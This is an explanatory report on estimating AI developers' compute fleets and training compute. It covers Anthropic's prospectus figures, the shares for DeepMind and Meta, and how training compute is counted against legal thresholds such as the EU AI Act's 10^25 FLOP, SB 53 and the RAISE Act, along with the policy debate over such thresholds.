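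Epoch AI checks the result against the two Amazon campuses mentioned earlier. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus, part of Amazon's Project Rainier, had about 470,000 H100e, and the Mississippi campus had about 200,000. Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic was the only user in Mississippi, so it puts Anthropic's capacity at the two campuses at 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. This rules out a total much below half a million but does not confirm the memo's figure of 1.19 million. To reach that figure, Anthropic would have needed roughly as much again in other rented chips, which no outsider has counted.

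Spending data seemed to contradict the memo. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, while the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic might have grown mostly late in the year or paid less for its chips.

Comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI also have to account for the computing that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for cloud customers. Anthropic pays for this computing, so Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total, of which it made up roughly 10% in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent computing at Microsoft, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

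### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, which contains audited figures for 2023 to 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so compute and infrastructure cost about $7.2 billion, only 6% more than the figure in the press report that Epoch AI had used.

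The prospectus also supports the idea that growth came late in the year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a cost of $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $4.9 billion for the second half. The cost was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $5.6 billion fell in the second quarter, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

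Interpolating between these figures gives an annual rate of about $12 billion at the end of 2025. If Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e, as Epoch AI estimates, it was paying about $1.15 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.60 for OpenAI if the power model is right. A discount of that size is plausible for a company that relies heavily on Trainium chips and TPUs. The prospectus is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, but also with 0.9 million H100e at $1.50 or 1.4 million at $1.00.

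Uncertainty about prices is a much bigger problem for estimating Anthropic's compute today. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, which would pay for about 4 million H100e at $1.15 per H100e-hour. But some recent contracts are far more expensive. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwells, totaling about 280,000 H100e, so Google would be paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's spending would cover only 1 million H100e. Anthropic rents from both SpaceX and cheaper suppliers, so its average price is probably between these two.

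Anthropic's commitments are even less useful for estimating current capacity, partly because some contracts run for 20 years and many leases have not started. Forlini puts the commitments at $542–567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, at roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the totals differ because the measures in the prospectus overlap and cover different things. Anthropic has left its own total blank for now.

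Loan records show more clearly what is under construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five data centre projects for Anthropic with a combined IT power of 1.43 GW, about as much as the memo estimated for Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025. Separate loans pay for more than 1 GW of TPUs, but these will go into data centres of this kind, so adding the two figures would count the same capacity twice.

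### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 69% of that, or 3.4 million, was running. It then calculates:

DeepMind's compute = Google's running compute × (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

Here *c* is the share of Google's AI compute that serves its cloud business, *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud part and *b* is DeepMind's share of the rest. Epoch AI's middle values are 50% for *c*, 35% for *a* and 57% for *b*. DeepMind's overall share is then 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46%, which gives about 1.58 million H100e.

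Only *c* comes from a disclosure. Google's chief financial officer said around half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, though it is unclear whether this was measured by power, cost or computing speed.

Some of the compute in the cloud part counts toward DeepMind because Google's cloud business includes most business use of Gemini models. Epoch AI thinks this use accounted for less than 1 million of the roughly 2 million H100e in the cloud part. It reasons that Google had a smaller share of the business market than Anthropic, whose total inference capacity was probably under 1 million H100e. An error in the Anthropic estimate could therefore also make the DeepMind estimate wrong.

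The best clue to *b* is "Alphabet-level activities", an item in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and consists mainly of shared AI research, including salaries. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development (R&D) that year, so DeepMind could have had a similar amount of research compute. But Google also needs AI chips for advertising, search, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

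The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input | 90% range | DeepMind's compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips Google owns | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | 1.35–1.86 million |
| Share of them running | 55–88% | 1.26–2.02 million |
| Share serving the cloud business | 45–55% | 1.54–1.61 million |
| DeepMind's overall share | 32–67% | 1.09–2.29 million |

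The last row, which depends mostly on judgement, accounts for about 60% of the variance in the result on a logarithmic scale. A brief statement from Google about DeepMind's share would therefore improve the estimate much more than better chip counts would.

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training, presumably including research, uses about 40% of Google's total compute. Under Epoch AI's middle values, only about 29% goes to everything DeepMind does outside the cloud business, including Gemini's consumer services. Using 40% instead would raise DeepMind's total to about 2 million H100e, more than the median estimate for OpenAI. Public data are not enough to determine whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute at the end of 2025.

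The calculation for Meta is similar. The company owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52% of the running compute to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 81%, and describes this choice as "vibe-sy". Most of the evidence is analysts' estimates, including remarks on a podcast that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommending posts and advertisements.

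Meta's rented chips add about 91,000 H100e. Meta had signed cloud contracts worth $7–8 billion a year, but the financial accounts of one supplier, CoreWeave, suggest that little of this capacity was ready. CoreWeave's two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, accounted for 65% of its $2 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and no other customer accounted for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate of its contract.

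### Research, training and inference

A developer can use its chips to train models, run experiments or serve customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI, which relies on reported figures. That implies nearly 900,000 H100e for each, if an hour of computing cost the same for both. The R&D share was higher in 2024, and most of that year's R&D compute went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. A large R&D fleet is therefore weak evidence that a developer is training a very large model.

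Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on its own compute use. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three proposed public measures, which the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor. Anthropic estimated that for July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its R&D compute and R&D carried out by AI used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Converting these one-week shares into chips would require the company's total R&D compute.

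That total could matter for regulation. The evaluator METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that AI caused less than half of it once growth in R&D compute is included, and concludes that this favours rules restricting such compute. In the model behind this argument, doubling R&D compute while research labour stays the same speeds up software progress by 37%. A regulator could not enforce such a limit using estimates of a developer's whole fleet, because the developer can move chips between inference and research.

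### How busy the chips are

Epoch AI counts compute as used if the developer has access to working chips, even when some of them are idle. It does not model utilisation.

Indirect evidence suggests that Anthropic has had few chips to spare. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because server capacity had not kept up with demand. The prospectus, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes the company as consistently "compute-constrained". But a developer that runs short at the busiest hours can still have idle inference servers at night, unless it switches them to research.

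Berkeley Lab assumes 80% utilisation for training and 20% for inference, which would average 50% for a fleet split evenly between the two, like OpenAI's. The inference figure seems low for a developer that is turning customers away.

At full 8-bit speed all year, 1.74 million H100e would perform about 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP. As an illustration, if the chips were busy half the time and ran at 30% of peak speed when busy, they would perform 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. If they were busy 90% of the time and ran at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP. The second figure is 2.4 times the first, a larger ratio than that between the ends of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's chips. Outsiders have no public measurements for choosing between the two figures.

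### Revenue and token counts as evidence of inference

Customers pay for inference, so revenue ought to give some idea of its scale. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic, which means that serving customers costs between 20% and 60% of revenue. If all of that cost is computing, the results are:

| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $11.6 billion |
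| Total compute cost | $7.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Implied cost of inference | $0.9–2.7 billion | $2.3–7.0 billion |
| Inference as a share of compute | 13–38% | 41% to all of it |

For 2025, the calculation supports Epoch AI's view that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. By mid-2026, revenue had grown so much faster than compute costs that the same method could only set a lower limit on inference.

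Changes in revenue are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, while compute costs rose to nearly $10 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell from about $2.10 to $1.70. Anthropic may have done more research, paid more for chips or earned less from each request.

Revenue is an even worse basis for comparing companies' compute use. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year by August 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly earning $65 billion. But OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing but still use compute. The companies have also counted sales through cloud providers differently. Early in 2026, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's revenue would have been about a quarter lower under OpenAI's accounting rules.

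Some developers, Google among them, have announced how many tokens their models process. Tokens are closer to actual computing work than revenue is, and a common approximation is:

inference FLOP = 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and many models use only some of them for each token. Suppose a developer announces that its models process a quadrillion (10^15) tokens a month. This takes 10^26 FLOP if the models use 50 billion parameters per token, and 10^27 if they use 500 billion. At 10% of peak speed, 10^26 FLOP would need about 200,000 H100e running all month, and 10^27 would need about 2 million. Leading developers rarely publish the number of parameters, and one announced token total may combine models of very different sizes.

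An analyst could avoid that problem by using measured speeds, but those also vary widely. If a quadrillion tokens a month were all output, generating them would take about 7,900 of the Nvidia systems described earlier if each served 1,536 requests at once, and about 480,000 if each served five. Token totals may also include input tokens, which take less time to process than output tokens take to generate.

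Therefore, neither revenue nor token counts give an independent estimate of inference compute good enough to check the chip figures. They can show that demand is growing, and in some years revenue can set a useful limit on inference compute. Only the developers know how they currently split compute between R&D and inference.

### The leaders' share and rules aimed only at them

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. The developers' share of the world's AI compute depends on how much of that compute was running at the end of 2025.

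| | If 16 million H100e were running | If 12 million were running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 22% | 30% |
| All five | 38% | 47% |

The second column assumes a longer deployment lag, which also lowers the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Without those two reductions, the total would be just over half. Including the compute that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers could raise the total by up to about five percentage points. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest presumably goes to smaller developers, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics, but nobody has published a full breakdown.

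On these estimates, a rule that applied only to these five companies would leave out at least half of the world's AI compute. That gap would be serious for a rule about electricity use or the total amount of AI work, but less so for one meant to oversee the developers with the most resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It also notes that developers with less compute can try to compensate by using it more efficiently.

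A fixed list of names could also miss a large developer. Epoch AI says it knows little about the scale of Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI development. The 6 to 10 million H100e outside the five could supply several more companies of OpenAI's size, although much of it is already committed under long contracts. Compute can also move quickly from one developer to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e that had been part of SpaceXAI's compute. A duty based on how much compute a company uses would adjust to such changes, but it would need figures that the companies themselves report.

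The leading developers' share of the world's compute will probably rise. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Recent spending also suggests a rising share. Anthropic's is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You, while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. But if chip prices are rising, the developers' compute is growing more slowly than their spending.

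## Estimating the compute that trained a model, and applying legal thresholds

Laws that regulate AI models by size set thresholds for the compute used to train a single model, not for a developer's whole fleet. If the developer publishes a few details, anyone can calculate that figure in two ways. Otherwise, outsiders must rely on leaks, costs and test scores.

### Two formulas

The first formula uses the size of the model and the amount of text in its training:

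training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, or 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about 4 more.

The second formula uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch AI puts utilisation, here meaning the share of peak speed, at around 30–50% for large training runs.

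Meta published the inputs for both formulas when it released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training took 30.84 million H100-hours at a reported utilisation of 38–43%. Meta used 16-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
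| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware, at 40% utilisation | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.4 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

The second result is 16% higher, perhaps because the chip hours include interrupted work or later training stages. Without Meta's utilisation figure, an analyst using the typical range of 30–50% would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

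Using the peak speed for the wrong number format can cause a much larger error. With the H100's 8-bit speed, the hardware estimate for Llama would double to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Counting parameters that a model does not use for each token overstates its training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so multiplying 6 by the parameters used and the number of tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and above the threshold.

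### Models whose developers publish too little

Most leading developers do not publish enough information to use either formula. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that ends in mid-2025.

| Epoch AI's confidence | Models | Examples | Usual basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 | Parameters and tokens, or hardware and training time |
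| Low precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Partial hardware reports, costs or benchmark scores |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Comparison with other models and the developer's resources |

None of the nine high-precision models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. It also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule out.

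Developers are disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers' openness out of 100, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI, a research institute that publishes an annual AI Index, reports that leading laboratories have stopped disclosing parameter counts. It adds that outsiders can still estimate training compute, but often with large errors.

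A leak or partial disclosure about hardware is the best starting point for estimating training compute. Epoch AI used the reported hardware and training time to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

An analyst who knows only the cost of a training run can divide it by the hourly rental price of a chip to get chip hours, then use the hardware formula. For example, $20 million would rent 10 million H100 hours at $2 each. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, those hours would provide 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At $4 per hour, the estimate falls to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Vague statements about cost widen the range further. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

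Benchmark scores are a weaker source. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses it to estimate the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. It then takes the median estimate across benchmarks. To test the method, the researchers left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

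Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their answers by using more compute at inference. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so benchmark scores have become much less useful for estimating training compute.

Some classifications depend on assumptions about other models. Inflection AI announced that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But Inflection had reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much and put it on the list.

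In its main database of models, Epoch AI uses three labels for how far an estimate could be off in either direction. The table shows how high an estimate must be for that error not to bring it below a legal threshold.

| Label | Possible error | Safely above 10^25 | Safely above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
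| Speculative | Factor of 30 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 |

The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of key findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An estimate of that size would be safely above the EU threshold even if it were labeled "Speculative", but it would be safely above 10^26 FLOP only if it were labeled "Confident".

Errors matter most for models close to a threshold. Six of the 25 compute figures on Epoch AI's list are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, including those for Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, spans the threshold in US state laws.

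### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 10^26 operations | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

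The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider then has to test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California requires developers above its threshold to publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Outsiders can usually check a large company's revenue more easily than its training compute, which helps them tell which developers have the strictest duties. The law does not require developers to publish their compute figures.

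### How providers have to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both formulas. Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training may therefore finish sooner, but the switch does not reduce the number of operations it must count.

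The two results for Llama 3.1 differ by only 16%, so they would pass this accuracy test. But a provider could report 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP when it had actually used 10^25 and still be within the margin.

The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model's estimated compute exceeds a threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, training an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, which gives just over 10^23 FLOP. It generally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below that threshold.

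For the systemic-risk threshold, providers have to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counts | Need not count |
| --- | --- |
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
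| Earlier training of parameters that the provider reuses or merges | Training a parent model for distillation |
| | Training reward models, and research that only teaches the staff something |

Synthetic data are training examples that a model generates, and distillation means training one model to imitate another. Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on the rules for both. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a model with 400 billion parameters. Training takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

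If the developer discarded half of the text it generated, it would have to generate twice as much, and the total would rise to 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. An outsider who knew only the model's parameters and training tokens would underestimate the total by a factor of 28.

California's law counts the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Its definition does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have quite different totals under the two laws.

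In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. The Commission's list does not name this method, but the compute used to update the parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, as production of private synthetic data. This could add a large amount of compute, which the first formula misses if an analyst enters only the tokens from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a broad collection of data.

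### Who must notify the Commission

A provider that places a model on the EU market, even if it is based outside the EU, has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they have to keep monitoring the total. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method.

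The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that free, open-source release does not exempt models with systemic risk. Providers of models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, which include most of the models on Epoch AI's list, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house does not always avoid the rules. The Commission's definition of placing a model on the market includes internal use that is essential for providing a service to others.

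A company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know that amount and the original model has systemic risk, it can use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as the cutoff instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's explanation of the guidelines.

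Under Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission can designate a model without waiting for a notification if it learns about the model in another way. It can also designate a model below the threshold that matches the most advanced ones in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include training compute, which the Commission may infer from estimated cost, training time or energy consumption.

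The Commission may therefore use its own estimate, and the Act does not say how accurate it has to be. A provider would have good grounds to challenge a decision that rested only on an estimate with a tenfold error. But providers must keep records of the computing resources used for training and hand them over on request, so the Commission can ask for the real figure first. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

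### Using public data to choose a threshold

Public datasets show roughly how many models a threshold would cover. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Two of these were also above 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore have excluded 31 of the 33 models then listed above it.

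These counts also help a regulator judge its workload. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people.

The choice of models affects where a compute threshold is set. To set its threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, the Commission looked at eight models with roughly one billion parameters, which had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier selection included models that academics and non-profit groups had trained for research with less compute. The Commission removed them as unrepresentative and changed the level it had first proposed. Even among the eight, parameter count does not reliably indicate training compute. A model with 600 million parameters is above 10^23 FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model's developer trained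 it on 11 times as many tokens.

### The 2025 forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of notable models, meaning those that are widely used, highly cited or otherwise important. It first projects the compute used in each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and training time. In the median scenario, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year.

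The researchers then looked at how compute had been distributed across models since 2010, relative to the largest run. They adjusted this distribution for the number of models they expected to have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. They then projected the total number of models, drew random samples from the distribution and counted how many passed each threshold.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
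| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast relies partly on judgement. Thirteen Epoch AI employees predicted two of the inputs, and the scenarios roughly match their average prediction. The researchers also lowered their spending assumptions after finding that the original ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

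The number of models above the threshold rises quickly because the threshold is fixed while training compute grows. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training run becomes ten times larger in about 18 months. Every model trained with more than a tenth of the new largest run's compute then exceeds a threshold that only the largest run had reached 18 months earlier.

No good count is available yet to compare with the forecast. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Its list had two by mid-2025, and Grok 4 added a third that July. These figures fit a rising count but do not test the 2027 forecast. Counts could also fall below the forecast just because developers disclose less, since the forecast covers only publicly known models and draws on those with compute estimates.

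Hardware is unlikely to have been the obstacle. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision. By Epoch AI's central estimates, four of the five leading developers each had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. It is less certain that they chose to use so much compute on individual models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports of weaker returns from larger pre-training runs, though it argues that the race to scale them up is not over.

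At the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the forecast's main warning has already come true, since Epoch AI's list alone contains dozens of models that a regulator would have to deal with. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation from the European Parliament and member states. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

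A threshold set relative to other models could keep the number of covered models steady. Epoch AI's database, for example, defines "frontier models" as those in the top ten by training compute at release. But under a law with such a rule, a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to find out whether it was covered.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine. More training compute generally makes a model more capable, which increases the harm it could do through misuse or failure. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply and can estimate it before the model exists, which is not possible with test results. Using less compute to stay below the threshold would usually make the model worse. The filter also spares small companies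 that cannot afford large training runs.

Heim and Koessler would use evaluations of a model's capabilities, rather than compute, to determine which safety measures it ultimately needs. They accept that such evaluations track risk better than compute does, but a regulator cannot use them to decide which training runs to watch from the start.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for thresholds to work. More compute does not always mean more risk, and risk also depends heavily on how people use a model. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges the purpose of thresholds. A rough measure can be good enough for selecting models to examine, even if it would be a bad basis for banning them.

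*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) focuses on inference, where a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and selecting the best. It suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, but if it is roughly right for some dangerous capability, the model would fall below both the EU and American thresholds.

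With heavy inference, the user pays for extra computing with every answer, which limits large-scale misuse by people with few chips. This limit offers less protection against misuse for tasks where one good answer is enough, such as finding a serious software flaw.

Ansari also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. The EU's counting rules address some of these methods by requiring providers to include the compute used to train parameters they reuse. Distillation is a bigger gap because the compute used to train the parent model does not count, even if most of the smaller model's abilities come from the parent.

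Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to it. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%. Reinforcement learning has weakened this argument. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much compute as pre-training. Counting pre-training alone would miss about half of such a model's total. The broader definitions in the EU and California are therefore the better choice now, even though they are harder for outsiders to apply.

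Even a complete count of training compute would not reflect improvements that need little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. If such a technique adds 1% to the total, a model just below the threshold may become much more capable and still stay below it.

The EU can correct errors in both directions. If a model below 10^25 is unusually capable, the Commission can designate it. If a model is above the threshold, its provider can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission will consider how far above the threshold it is. This argument gets easier to make as the largest models grow. Training Grok 4 used about 50 times the threshold, so a new model at 1.2 × 10^25 would have used far less compute. But the provider has to supply the evidence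 and cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures.

These corrections make the first filter easier to defend, but they take staff time. Designation also depends on someone noticing the small model. Ansari accepts thresholds as a first filter but wants further rules for inference. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations, to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users, to identify the most widely used.

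They also see more efficient training as a reason to lower the threshold, while evidence that the models above it pose little risk would be a reason to raise it. By late 2026, both reasons could apply to the EU threshold, since a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can be more capable than GPT-4 was and still be far behind the leading models.

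## Which policy decisions the estimates can support

An estimate that is off by a factor of two can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. The table compares five tasks for which governments might use estimates of AI compute. In the "accuracy needed" column, the European Commission's 30% margin for training compute is a legal standard, while the other entries are judgements about how much a wrong number would matter.

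| Task | Quantity needed | Accuracy needed | What public data offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investing in public compute | Compute that researchers and small companies can use, and their unmet demand | A factor of two or three | Good figures for public machines, no chip numbers for clouds, nothing on unmet demand |
| Planning the grid | Peak demand in each place and year | 10–20% | Usually within a factor of 1.4 for known large sites, with opening dates off by months |
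| Deciding whom a rule covers | Number and size of models, developers or sites | A factor of two to choose a threshold, a few per cent close to it | Useful counts, but doubtful classifications close to the threshold |
| Checking declarations | Whatever the company declared | 30% for training compute in the EU | A possible error of 3 to 30 times for many models |
| Warning of a jump in capacity | Change from quarter to quarter | Enough to tell a jump from normal growth | A clear signal after two or three quarters |

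### Public investment in compute

A government considering buying a research supercomputer needs to know how much AI compute its universities and small companies can already use, and how much more they need. Rough figures are enough to judge the scale. Japan's public machine ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). One building at the Stargate campus in Abilene has about 20 times that capacity. Even if either figure were wrong by a factor of two, a machine like ABCI 3.0 could clearly support a lot of academic work but would be too small to match the leading developers' capacity.

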